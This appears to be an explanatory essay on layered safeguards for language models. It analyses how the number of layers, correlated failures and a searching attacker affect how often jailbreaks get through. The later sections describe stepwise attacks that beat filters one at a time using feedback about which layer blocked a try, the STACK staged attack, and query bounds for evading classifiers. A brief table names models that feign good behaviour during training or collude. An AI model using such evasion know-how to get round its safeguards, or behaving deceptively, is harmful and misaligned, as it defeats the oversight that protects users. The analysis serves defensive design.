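# How many safety layers are needed when the attacker searches a high-dimensional space

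## Layered safeguards, the searching attacker, and what dimension means

A company that offers a large language model to the public usually puts several safeguards around it, because no single safeguard stops every harmful request. A layer is any component that can block a request or a response (not a layer of neurons inside the model). Layers form a stack when a request must get past all of them to succeed. A jailbreak is an input written to get past a stack.

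Engineers call this approach defence in depth, and it is much older than AI. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* traces the company's version to aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles, where designers arrange protections so that an accident happens only if all of them fail.

The chance that an accident gets past every safety layer is roughly the product of the chances that it gets past each one. When an attacker keeps rewriting a request until a version gets through, the benefit of adding a layer also depends on how many things the attacker can change.

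### One request, four layers

Suppose a user asks a model how to purify a restricted chemical. An input filter reads the prompt first. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Anthropic built by training a language model to sort prompts, using examples generated from a written list of permitted and restricted topics. The list permits high-school chemistry but not the purification of restricted chemicals.

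If the filter misses a request, the request reaches the model, which its developer has trained to refuse requests like this one. This trained refusal is another layer, and its pass rate is the share of harmful inputs it fails to block. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Their pass rates on those tests were 8.5% and 41%, and would be different on another set.

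While the model composes an answer, an activation probe reads the numbers that the network computes on the way to each token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and raises a flag if the total crosses a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts that probes began as a research tool for finding out what information a network's internal state carries. They need very little extra computation because they reuse what the model has already computed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model uses about 377,000 operations per token, compared with some 8 billion for a separate small classifier. Probes can also be harder to get around than text filters, according to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), because they depend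 on the model's own processing of what it is writing.

The output classifier comes last. Sharma and colleagues' version estimates at every token how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. It has to work mid-answer because users see the words as they appear. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could evade this classifier, which checked only the answer, by getting the model to reply in coded terms that looked harmless without the prompt. They therefore switched to a classifier that checks the prompt and the answer together.

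Counting the components of such a system can overstate its number of layers. In the production version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and a weighted sum of the two scores determines whether an exchange is blocked. This saves a great deal of computing, but exchanges that the probe does not flag never reach the larger classifier, so an attacker who keeps the probe's score under its threshold gets past both.

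OpenAI also lists offline detection among its safeguards. This happens after the user already has the answer, so it cannot undo that attempt, but it can make the next one harder if the company closes the account.

### The Swiss cheese picture and the product rule

The usual image of layered safeguards comes from the psychologist James Reason, who studied how accidents happen in complex organisations. Each barrier is a slice of Swiss cheese, and its holes are its weaknesses. Harm occurs when holes in every slice line up and a hazard passes through. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) shows the diagram with AI safeguards as the slices, starting with training, followed by filters at deployment, monitoring, and the resilience of society at large.

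Behind the picture stands a product rule. If layer 1 passes a share p₁ of harmful inputs, layer 2 passes p₂, and so on up to layer k, the share that gets through the whole stack is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

Five layers that each let through 10% of attacks together let through 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Dung and Mai (2025) use the same arithmetic in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* to explain the appeal of layering. One safety technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a risk of 1 in 100, while ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of 1 in 10 billion, provided that they fail independently.

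The rule also implies that the weaker each layer is, the more layers a stack needs. If every layer passed 8.5% of harmful inputs, five layers would let through fewer than 1 in 100,000. If every layer passed 41%, it would take thirteen layers to reach that level. OpenAI did not publish these layer counts, which are calculated from its two refusal figures.

We can improve a stack by adding a slice or shrinking the holes. Health-care professionals seem to think mostly of the second. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) surveyed 85 people who said they knew the model well and asked how it suggested making care safer. They could choose more than one answer, and 76 chose plugging a hole while 27 chose adding a slice. Under the product rule, shrinking the holes also helps more in the five-layer stack above. Halving every pass rate cuts the total by a factor of 32, while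 adding a sixth layer of the same quality cuts it by a factor of 10.

Developers rarely publish even this much arithmetic. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes the complaint that "Everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth," then gives the product rule and the condition under which it holds.

That condition is independence. The exact formula for two layers multiplies the first layer's pass rate by the second layer's pass rate among inputs that the first let through. The product rule instead uses the second layer's pass rate across all inputs, which is correct only if getting past one layer reveals nothing about the chance of getting past the next. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, describe this as the special case of zero correlation. If all ten of Dung and Mai's techniques instead fail on exactly the same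 occasions, the risk stays at 10%.

The rule also assumes that real harmful inputs arrive like random draws from the stream of inputs over which the pass rate is calculated. Otherwise, P does not describe the stack's performance. Reason's model makes the same assumption. As Perneger explains it, the holes open and close at random, and the model emphasizes chance "as opposed to deliberate action". That suits a hospital, where errors such as mislabelled drugs are not designed to get past the pharmacy's checks.

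### An attacker needs one input

A person attacking a language model does study the procedure, or at least learns from the model's refusals. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, the attacker re-optimises the prompt against each defence. Even a few tries help. Bengio and colleagues report developers' own tests of prompt injection, in which attackers write inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards. Attackers given ten attempts succeeded about half the time.

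The surviving set contains every input that would serve the attacker's harmful purpose and that no layer blocks. The product rule estimates its size as a fraction of all the inputs that would serve that purpose if nothing blocked them. An attacker who searches doesn't care about this fraction, because any one surviving input will do. If ten million different prompts would serve the purpose and the stack passes 1 in 100,000, a random harmful prompt almost never gets through, but a hundred prompts still work.

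An input belongs to the surviving set if it passes every layer and the answer is still worth having. The second requirement helps the defender, because disguising a request can ruin the answer. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect by having Claude Opus 4 take GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, under two attacks that scrambled requests and answers. The model scored 74.2% without an attack, 49% under one of them and 32.3% under the other. Some disguises therefore degrade answers much less than others, and an attacker can search for those.

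### What dimension means

The number of inputs to search depends on the input dimension, which is the number of independent quantities an attacker can vary. For an image, these are the pixel values. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, so its dimension is 3,072. At 224 by 224 pixels, the dimension is 150,528. An attacker who wants the picture to look unchanged can change each value only slightly, and that limit is the attacker's change budget. Even within this budget, many variants remain. If each value in the smaller picture can go up one step of brightness, go down one step or stay the same, there are 3³⁰⁷² variants, a number with more than 1,400 digits, and a person would struggle to tell any of them from the original.

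Text works differently because the attacker can't change a token slightly and must pick each one from a fixed vocabulary. One attack that Alotaibi and Ahmed ran searches for 20 tokens to add to the end of a prompt. Suppose the vocabulary holds 100,000 tokens. The 20 positions then have 20 × 100,000, or two million, possible settings, and the attacker switches on one per position. The number of different endings is far larger, at 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰.

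Nearly all of those endings are gibberish. If only one in 10⁵⁰ would draw a harmful answer from an unprotected model, that leaves 10⁵⁰ useful endings, and five independent layers that each pass 10% would reduce them to 10⁴⁵ on average. The actual number could be far from that average because layers tend to pass or block similar texts together. The endings that get through may be concentrated in a few groups of similar texts, or there may be none. Still, a stack that blocks 99.999% of the useful endings can leave more than anyone could ever list.

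The cheese picture misleads here because its slices have so few cells. If each slice is a grid of ten by ten cells, with ten holes placed at random, then on average one cell is open through two slices and a tenth of a cell through three, so three slices usually seal the block. If a position instead has 20 coordinates, with ten possible values for each, there are 10²⁰ cells. Three slices with the same share of holes then leave about 10¹⁷ cells open, even though the pass rate is still 1 in 1,000.

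A filter passes or blocks each possible input, and the surviving set contains the inputs that every filter passes. The drawing also makes a safeguard look like a wall that an attacker tries to get round, although a filter has no location in space.

### A forum post and an unanswered question

OscarD (2025) brought several of these doubts together in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, a short post on the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement). OscarD starts from the suspicion that people only ever mention defence in depth with approval, but accepts that there are good reasons to approve of it. Spending on any one defence brings diminishing returns, so a thousandth nuclear warhead deters much less than a tenth. Different threats may need different barriers. People are bad at proving that a single barrier is sound, so it is wise to hedge, and even a barrier that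 fails can slow an attacker down or raise the alarm.

OscarD also raises objections to adding layers. They add complexity, they can share a cause of failure (every alarm in a building on one power supply) and, most relevant here, the adversary may be intelligent. OscarD argues that a sufficiently capable attacker may overcome any number of weak layers with very little extra effort. No number of consumer-grade firewalls will keep out a state's hackers if those hackers know of flaws that nobody else does. Chris Leong commented on the post that six children standing in front of a tank are not defence in depth.

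The argument holds for tanks. If each layer stops everyone below some level of skill and nobody above it, a stack stops only the people its strongest layer would stop alone. It is much less clear that language-model safeguards behave like that, because they test for different things. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the prompt that beats a filter for improbable-looking text differs from the one that beats a classifier trained to judge harmful content. An attacker who faces both has to get a single input past them, which can be harder than beating either alone. OscarD concedes that layers with little correlation could be very useful even if each has only a small chance of blocking an attack.

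Another commenter, zeshen, objected that safety engineers do not choose between many leaky barriers and one good one, because they want a second barrier even when the first is excellent. OscarD replied that someone has to choose because budgets are limited.

The comment closest to this subject came from a user called niplav, who noted that real-world plans have very many dimensions and suggested imagining a point inside a high-dimensional ball, with barriers that have holes in them placed to block every straight path out. niplav asked how the number of barriers needed grows with the dimension and guessed that it would take many more as the dimension rises, then withdrew the guess: "Nevermind, I was confused about this." Nobody in the thread pursued the question. The geometry of straight paths does not quite fit safeguards that judge every input wherever it lies, but a similar question applies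 to them. How many tests does it take before no useful input passes them all, and how does that number rise with the number of quantities an attacker can vary? This question can be answered, given assumptions about what the tests look like.

An empty surviving set is a very demanding standard, though. Even a bicycle lock with a four-digit code does not meet it, because some code opens the lock. Whether a thief can find that code depends on how many codes the thief can try and whether failed tries provide any clues. Even if they could find it, most thieves would not make the effort, since trying ten thousand codes at a few seconds each is a long day's work in public for a second-hand bicycle. Similarly, someone can prove that an input passes a stack of safeguards without knowing how to find it, and such an input may still exist after a thousand hours of failed attempts. Searching for one in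 a language model takes queries and computing time, and leads to closed accounts and spoiled answers. A layer can make the search much harder while leaving the surviving set far from empty.

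## What happens to the product rule when layers fail together

The product rule requires safeguards to fail independently, but two safeguards can tend to fail together even if they have no parts in common. If a prompt filter and an output classifier both learned mostly from English examples, a request in a rare language may get past both for the same reason. For two layers, a short formula gives how much such an overlap raises the chance that both fail.

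### Two layers

Suppose two layers judge the same harmful inputs. For each input, let b₁ be 1 if layer 1 passes it and 0 if layer 1 blocks it, and define b₂ likewise for layer 2. The average of b₁ over all inputs is layer 1's pass rate, p₁, and the average of b₂ is layer 2's pass rate, p₂. The product b₁b₂ equals 1 only when both layers pass the input, so its average is the joint pass rate, P.

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so P is p₁p₂ plus the covariance of b₁ and b₂. A covariance also equals the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, and a quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Therefore

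P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

Suppose each of two layers passes 10% of harmful inputs and the correlation between their failures is 0.5. Then P = 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, so 5.5% of harmful inputs get past both layers, compared with 1% under independence. The second layer stops 45% of what the first one missed, while an independent layer would have stopped 90%. The pair's effective number of layers is about 1.26, because 1.26 independent layers would also let through 5.5% of harmful inputs (0.1^1.26 ≈ 0.055).

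The correlation is easy to misread because, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, it cannot reach 1 unless the two pass rates are equal. If one layer passes 1% of harmful inputs and the other passes 10%, the highest possible correlation is about 0.30. At that value, the looser layer passes everything the stricter one passes, so it adds no protection, although 0.30 may look like a mild overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed also warn that the formula needs both layers to judge the same input. Researchers who attack each layer separately, with a different prompt for each, learn which harmful requests both layers are vulnerable to, but not how often one prompt beats both.

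With three layers, knowing the correlation between every pair is not enough to calculate the share of inputs that pass all three. If each layer passes 10% of inputs and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, that share can be anywhere from 1% to 5.5%. The exact figure depends on how the layers' mistakes are spread over the inputs.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee modeled this kind of joint failure for NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They studied N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Engineers had long protected hardware by duplicating parts, and they hoped that separately written programs would fail independently, as worn-out parts roughly do.

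Eckhardt and Lee imagined the population of programmers who might have written the program. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the share of that population whose programs would get x wrong. For safeguards, we can imagine all the layers that a developer might have built with the same methods and data. Then θ(x), which we can call the difficulty of x, is the share of those layers that would let the harmful input x through.

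Building a stack of k layers now amounts to picking k of them at random. For any one input the picks are independent, so the chance that all k layers pass it is θ(x) multiplied by itself k times. The joint pass rate is the average of this over all harmful inputs:

Pₖ = E[θ(X)ᵏ],

where E stands for the average and X for a randomly chosen harmful input.

For two layers, the joint pass rate is the average of a square, which equals the square of the average plus the variance. So P₂ = p² + Var(θ), where p is the average pass rate of a single layer. Variance is never negative, so the joint pass rate is at least p². It equals p² only if every input is equally difficult (apart from inputs that never occur).

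The same holds for longer stacks. Inputs that get past the first few layers tend to be harder to catch, so the next layer passes at least its usual share, p, of them. Each new layer therefore multiplies the joint pass rate by at least p, and k layers together pass at least pᵏ of all inputs.

This can happen without the teams copying from each other. Eckhardt and Lee compare it to tossing two coins under varying conditions. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under the other 60%. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time overall, so both would land tails together 25% of the time if they were independent. They actually do so 26% of the time, because the same conditions affect both coins even though neither coin influences the other.

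The gap can be much bigger when difficulty is very uneven. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, every program handles about 99% of inputs correctly, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. Based on the difficulties Eckhardt and Lee list, two programs picked from that population would fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. They calculated that a majority vote would need 17 programs to get the failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five under the independence formula.

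### The floor

Some inputs may defeat every layer a developer knows how to build. Suppose 1% of harmful inputs do this, and each layer passes a random 10% of the rest. A single layer then passes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1, or 10.9%, and a stack of k layers passes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1ᵏ.

| Layers | Share that passes all of them | Share predicted by independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 1.19% |
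| 3 | 1.10% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 1.00% | 0.0015% |
| 10 | 1.00% | 0.00000002% |

With five layers, the true joint pass rate is about 650 times the rate the product rule predicts. Adding more layers of the same kind barely lowers the true rate, because it can't fall below the share of inputs with a difficulty of 1. The effective number of layers therefore never rises above 2.1.

A developer could easily miss this, because the correlation between any two of these layers is only 0.08, which looks close to independence. A test with 100 harmful inputs also has a 37% chance of including none of the troublesome 1%. Testing the whole stack directly avoids the need to assume independence, but establishing a very low pass rate takes many tests. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000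 tests without a failure. For 1 in 100,000, it takes about 460,000. The test inputs also have to resemble the inputs the system will meet in use, which is hard to arrange when an attacker chooses what the system meets.

Adding a layer without the same blind spot helps more, even if that layer is a poor one. A sixth layer of the same kind would reduce the joint pass rate from 1.0010% to 1.0001%. A layer that catches only half of all harmful inputs, including half of those that get past the other five, would reduce it to 0.5%.

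Eckhardt and Lee also found a floor for majority voting, which is higher because a vote goes wrong on any input that most programs get wrong. Adding programs can even make a voting system worse, since a larger vote is more likely to reflect the majority's mistake. In a stack where any layer can block a request, adding a layer can't let more harmful inputs through, provided that it leaves the other layers and their inputs unchanged.

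### Layers built to differ

The floor and the penalty both come from picking every layer from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function. If θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the difficulties of an input for designs A and B, the joint pass rate is

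P = E[θ_A(X)θ_B(X)] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The variance has become a covariance, which can be negative. In that case the pair does better than independent layers would.

Suppose half of all harmful prompts look like gibberish and half read like ordinary prose. A filter for improbable text passes 1% of the gibberish and 19% of the prose, while a classifier trained on content passes 19% of the gibberish and 1% of the prose. Each lets through 10% overall. Together they let through 0.19%, about a fifth of the 1% expected if they failed independently. Two filters of the first design would let through 1.81%, nearly twice that 1%.

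Mixing designs is sensible even when nobody knows which inputs each design tends to miss. In this model, the joint pass rate of a mixed pair is never higher than the geometric mean of the rates for the two unmixed pairs. Mixing therefore can't be worse than using the worse design twice, though it can be worse than using the better design twice.

A negative covariance is not guaranteed, though. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the formula to an AI model that writes software and another that checks it for flaws. The covariance can't be negative if the same difficulty makes flaws both more likely to appear and harder to notice. Ghanem argues that shared training data would have this effect, because the checker would tend to regard the builder's typical flaws as normal.

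Littlewood and colleagues distinguish between letting teams make their own choices and forcing them to use different tools or methods. Either approach makes the programs look different, but the benefit depends on whether they fail on different inputs. Aircraft designers go further when they measure speed or altitude with instruments that rely on different physical principles. An activation probe and a text classifier also work from different evidence, but they may still fail on the same prompts, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's measurements give little reason to assume otherwise.

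Keeping teams apart also has a drawback. Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing did so because diverse software would restrict communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps guard against mistakes in the requirements.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile system

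*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of independence. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system, working separately from the same specification. The program takes radar readings and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a trusted reference program.

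The programs were individually very good, with six never failing and 23 giving the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed at once on two of those. The reported count is 100.5 standard deviations above what independence predicts. This implies an expected count of about 126, so joint failures were about ten times as common as they would have been if the programs had failed independently.

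Many of the shared mistakes came from difficult parts of the problem, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would suggest. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, but rounding errors can make the results differ in borderline cases. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts were hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar. Students at different universities also made some of the same mistakes.

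Knight and Leveson cautioned that their experiment used a single, fairly small program and that the result might not hold for others. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation suggests, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method objected to the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of describing it inaccurately.

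### The same test with AI programmers

Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 acceptance tests.

At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, 3.7 times the roughly 115 that independence predicts. That is a smaller excess than among the students. But among the 21 programs that failed at least once, 121 of the 210 possible pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Some of these 121 paired programs written by different agents in different languages.

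Most of the trouble came from the specification's test of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs measured the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, flat triangle that circle is much bigger than the smallest one that contains them.

Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs and found that a majority vote lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst trio failed 419 times. Trios at the 95th percentile also failed 419 times, as one would expect if many programs shared a fault that voting among them could not remove. Ron and colleagues regard the overall improvement as strong evidence for using several agents. Twenty-seven programs never failed, and an engineer who could identify one of them would not have needed a vote, but nobody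 could be sure which they were before running the million tests.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested more varied tasks, using programs by twelve language models for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. Majority votes among three programs delivered 43% of the benefit expected if the programs failed independently, and votes among five delivered 44%. When all the programs came from one model, the figures fell to 27% and 24%. The most complementary pair of models reached 59% with three programs and 69% with five.

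Changing the prompt had very little effect on how much the failures overlapped. If this carries over to safeguards, a second classifier made by giving the same model new instructions would probably add little protection. The failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted inputs, than on ordinary inputs, which is a bad sign for a defence against people who look for unusual inputs.

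No combination of models beat the strongest single model. The best pair produced fully correct answers 97% of the time under a vote, while one of its members did so 98% of the time alone. This result depends on voting, in which two weaker programs can overrule a better one. In a stack, one good layer is enough to block a request, whatever the other layers decide. The experiments with written programs support the claim that building components separately does not make their failures independent, but the percentages do not transfer directly to safeguards. The tests also came from random generators or test writers, not from an attacker searching for an input that defeats every program at once.

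### Which alignment techniques share weaknesses

Alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make a model behave well, can also share weaknesses. Dung and Mai examined which of seven conditions might make each of seven techniques fail.

Three of the techniques train a model on judgments of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the judgments come from people, and in RLAIF they come from another AI. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor is less capable than the model that learns from it. Debate has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, and their combined work trains a stronger one. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and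 predict without pursuing goals of its own.

| Condition | Techniques it may defeat |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification (debate unclear) |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate (Scientist AI unclear) |
| Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
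| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate (Scientist AI unclear) |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

The three feedback methods are cheap and fit easily into companies' existing training, but five of the seven conditions threaten all three. Adding RLAIF to RLHF may therefore give little protection against those five. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since only the last condition clearly threatens both. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, although nobody has shown that debate works as part of training a leading model.

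The table's entries are judgments based on argument and earlier literature, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. They did not run experiments or estimate how likely each condition is, so we can't get a joint failure rate from the table. If a condition had a 5% chance of holding and was certain to defeat every technique in use, the risk of them all failing together could not go below 5%. But the table shows only that a technique has a real chance of failing under a condition, and two techniques might fail under the same condition on different occasions. Some entries are also debatable. The table lists iterated amplification as having no problem with deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai accept in the accompanying text that AIs working on separate parts of a task might deceive and collude.

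Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails under unusual conditions to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. They would also keep some techniques in reserve, so developers can switch to them if a condition that defeats the current ones turns out to hold.

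## How search changes the cost of getting through a stack

Attackers can make many tries and learn from each failure, so they may need far fewer tries than a stack's joint pass rate suggests.

### The stack as one classifier

Let A₁ be the set of inputs that layer 1 accepts, A₂ the set that layer 2 accepts, and so on. If any layer can block a request, the stack accepts only the inputs that lie in all of these sets:

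A = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₖ.

Someone who sees only whether a request succeeds can't tell the stack from a single classifier with accepted region A. This also covers layers that read the answer, because their sets contain the prompts whose answers pass. (A model that picks its words partly at random may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt then has a chance of passing instead of a fixed result.)

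A new layer can shrink the region A or leave it unchanged, but a small region is not always hard to find. If each wheel of a four-digit bicycle lock clicks faintly at the right digit, a thief can set the wheels one at a time and needs to try at most 40 settings instead of 10,000.

### Blind search and stepwise search

Suppose a stack has k = 5 independent layers and each passes a fraction p = 1% of harmful inputs. A blind attacker draws every input at random and ignores the results of earlier tries. Each try succeeds with probability pᵏ, so the attacker needs an average of p⁻ᵏ = 10 billion tries. At one try per second, that takes about 317 years.

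Now suppose the input has five separate parts, each of which affects only one layer, and the attacker can see which layer blocked each try. A stepwise attacker varies the first part until it passes layer 1, which takes 1/p = 100 tries on average, then keeps that part and starts on the next. Getting through the whole stack takes about k/p = 500 tries, or a little over eight minutes.

A sixth layer would raise the blind attacker's average from 10 billion tries to 1 trillion, and the stepwise attacker's from 500 to 600.

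If the pass rates differ, the blind attacker needs 1/(p₁p₂…pₖ) tries and the stepwise attacker needs about 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₖ. The strictest layer usually accounts for most of that sum. If one layer passes 0.1% of harmful inputs and four others pass 10% each, the four weak layers multiply the blind attacker's work by 10,000 but add only 40 tries to the 1,000 that the stepwise attacker needs for the strict layer. OscarD suspects that a capable attacker can overcome many weak layers with little extra effort, which is true of the stepwise attacker.

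Researchers at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested something similar on a language model with an input filter and an output filter (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025, *STACK*). Existing attacks on the whole pipeline succeeded on 0% of a set of clearly harmful requests, while an attack that dealt with the components in turn, and could see which one had blocked a request, succeeded on 71%. The existing attacks also were not adapted to the defence, so working in stages may not account for the whole difference.

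### When the shortcut fails

The figure of 500 tries holds only if the attacker gets feedback about individual layers and the parts of the input do not interfere with each other.

Without feedback, an attacker who has found a part that satisfies layer 1 can't tell, because the other four layers still block the request. If the attacker has no other information, the search again takes 10 billion tries.

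Many stacks give partial feedback. For example, a user can tell a prompt that was rejected at once from an answer that stops halfway. Suppose the attacker can tell only whether the first two layers or the last three blocked a try. If the parts still do not interfere, getting past the first two takes 10,000 tries on average and getting past the last three takes a million. The total of 1.01 million is far more than the 500 needed with full feedback, but only about a ten-thousandth of the number needed with none. Developers can therefore gain a lot by hiding which layer blocked a request, as well as by limiting attempts.

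Interference occurs when a change that gets past one layer spoils what worked against another. This is likely when all the layers read the same text. Suppose each change has a chance r of leaving any one earlier success intact, and that an attacker whose change fails goes back to the best version so far. When the attacker reaches layer i, a change must get past that layer and preserve i − 1 earlier successes. If these events are independent, the average number of tries is

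1/p + 1/(pr) + 1/(pr²) + … + 1/(prᵏ⁻¹).

For five layers with pass rates of 1%, this gives the following costs.

| Chance that a change preserves an earlier success | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| 100% | 500 |
| 90% | 624 |
| 50% | 3,100 |
| 10% | 1.1 million |
| 1% | 10.1 billion |

In the last row, an input that got past the earlier layers is, once changed, no more likely to get past them again than a fresh random input, so the attacker gains nothing by working in steps. In the rows between, each further layer multiplies the number of tries needed for the next stage by 1/r. A new layer therefore helps most when the changes that get past it tend to set off the layers already in place. This may be true of the filter for improbable text and the content classifier that Alotaibi and Ahmed compared, since different prompts beat them. In the extreme case where no input gets past both layers,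 no amount of searching helps.

### What independence is worth against a searching attacker

Some people object to all studies of correlated failures, including Dung and Mai's analysis of alignment techniques. They argue that correlations measured in ordinary use are of little use for predicting failures against an intelligent opponent, who can make normally separate failures happen together.

If all five layers passed exactly the same 1% of inputs, the blind attacker and the stepwise attacker would each need 100 tries on average. Making the layers fully independent raises the blind attacker's average to 10 billion tries, a factor of 100 million, but raises the stepwise attacker's to only 500, a factor of five. A developer who measured zero correlation between the layers and concluded that the stack was nearly impenetrable would greatly overestimate its protection against the stepwise attacker.

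The objection is right that layers measured as independent can fall at either extreme in the table above. Five layers can fail independently on random inputs whether the attacker can adjust the input for one layer at a time or has to redraw all of it with every change. Their correlation in ordinary use is zero in both cases, but getting through the stack takes 500 tries in the first case and 10 billion in the second.

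Dependence between layers still matters for security. The chance r is itself a measure of that dependence, and it greatly affects how much effort an attack takes. Researchers have to estimate r from the inputs an attacker produces while searching, because ordinary harmful requests don't contain that information. Ordinary correlations are still useful for predicting what happens when people don't search, such as when users ask for something harmful once and give up. The objection is strongest when the attacker is very capable and can find ways to adjust an input for one layer without affecting how the others respond.

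### Searching with nothing but pass or block

An attacker who learns nothing about individual layers may still do much better than by guessing. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies a spammer whose ideal message is blocked by a filter. The spammer already has some message that passes, perhaps an ordinary email with no sales pitch, and can send test messages to see whether the filter blocks them. Each change to the ideal message makes the pitch less effective. The paper asks how many test messages, or queries, the spammer needs to find one that passes and is nearly as effective as any passing message can be.

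A linear filter blocks a message if a weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. If the features can vary continuously, the number of queries an attacker needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the input dimension d. Blind search over a grid of possible inputs needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with d.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) extended the result to filters with curved or many-sided boundaries, if either the accepted or the blocked region is convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set, which is true of a solid ball but not of a doughnut.

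The number of queries depends on which region is convex and on how the attacker measures the size of a change. The attacker can add up the changes to all the features or take the straight-line distance between the old and new inputs. In the table, L is the number of times the attacker must halve the uncertainty about the size of the smallest successful change (on a logarithmic scale) to reach the desired accuracy.

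| Convex region | Measure of cost | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Sum of changes or straight-line distance | At most about d⁵, ignoring constants and logarithms |
| Blocked | Sum of changes | At most about L + √L × d, ignoring constants |
| Blocked | Straight-line distance | At least exponential in d |

For the second row, the inputs that cost at most C form a diamond around the ideal message. Each of its 2d corners differs from the ideal message in a single feature. If the blocked region is convex and contains every corner, it contains the whole diamond. The attacker then needs at most 2d queries to establish that no input costing C or less gets through, and can try a larger C.

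Suppose an attacker altering an image with 3,072 pixel values knows that the smallest change that evades the classifier is between 1 and 1,000 units, and wants to find one within 10% of that size. Nelson and colleagues prove a bound that puts this at no more than about 43,000 queries.

Under straight-line distance, the diamond becomes a ball, which has no corners to check. To guarantee a distance within twice the minimum, any method needs at least (4/3)^((d−2)/2) queries in d dimensions in the worst case. That is about 1.3 million queries for 100 dimensions and 2.3 trillion for 200.

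A stack of linear filters belongs in the first row. If two inputs pass every filter, every input on the line between them does too, so the accepted region is convex however many filters there are. The method behind the d⁵ bound takes a random walk through the accepted region and uses the points it visits to cut away parts where the input would have to change too much. It needs roughly d cuts, d sample points per cut and d³ steps per point. Each step checks whether the whole stack accepts a point, so the bound does not depend on the number of filters.

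Adding filters can lengthen the search by narrowing the accepted region, but the number of cuts grows only with the logarithm of the narrowing. Making the region a million times narrower adds only twice as many cuts as making it a thousand times narrower.
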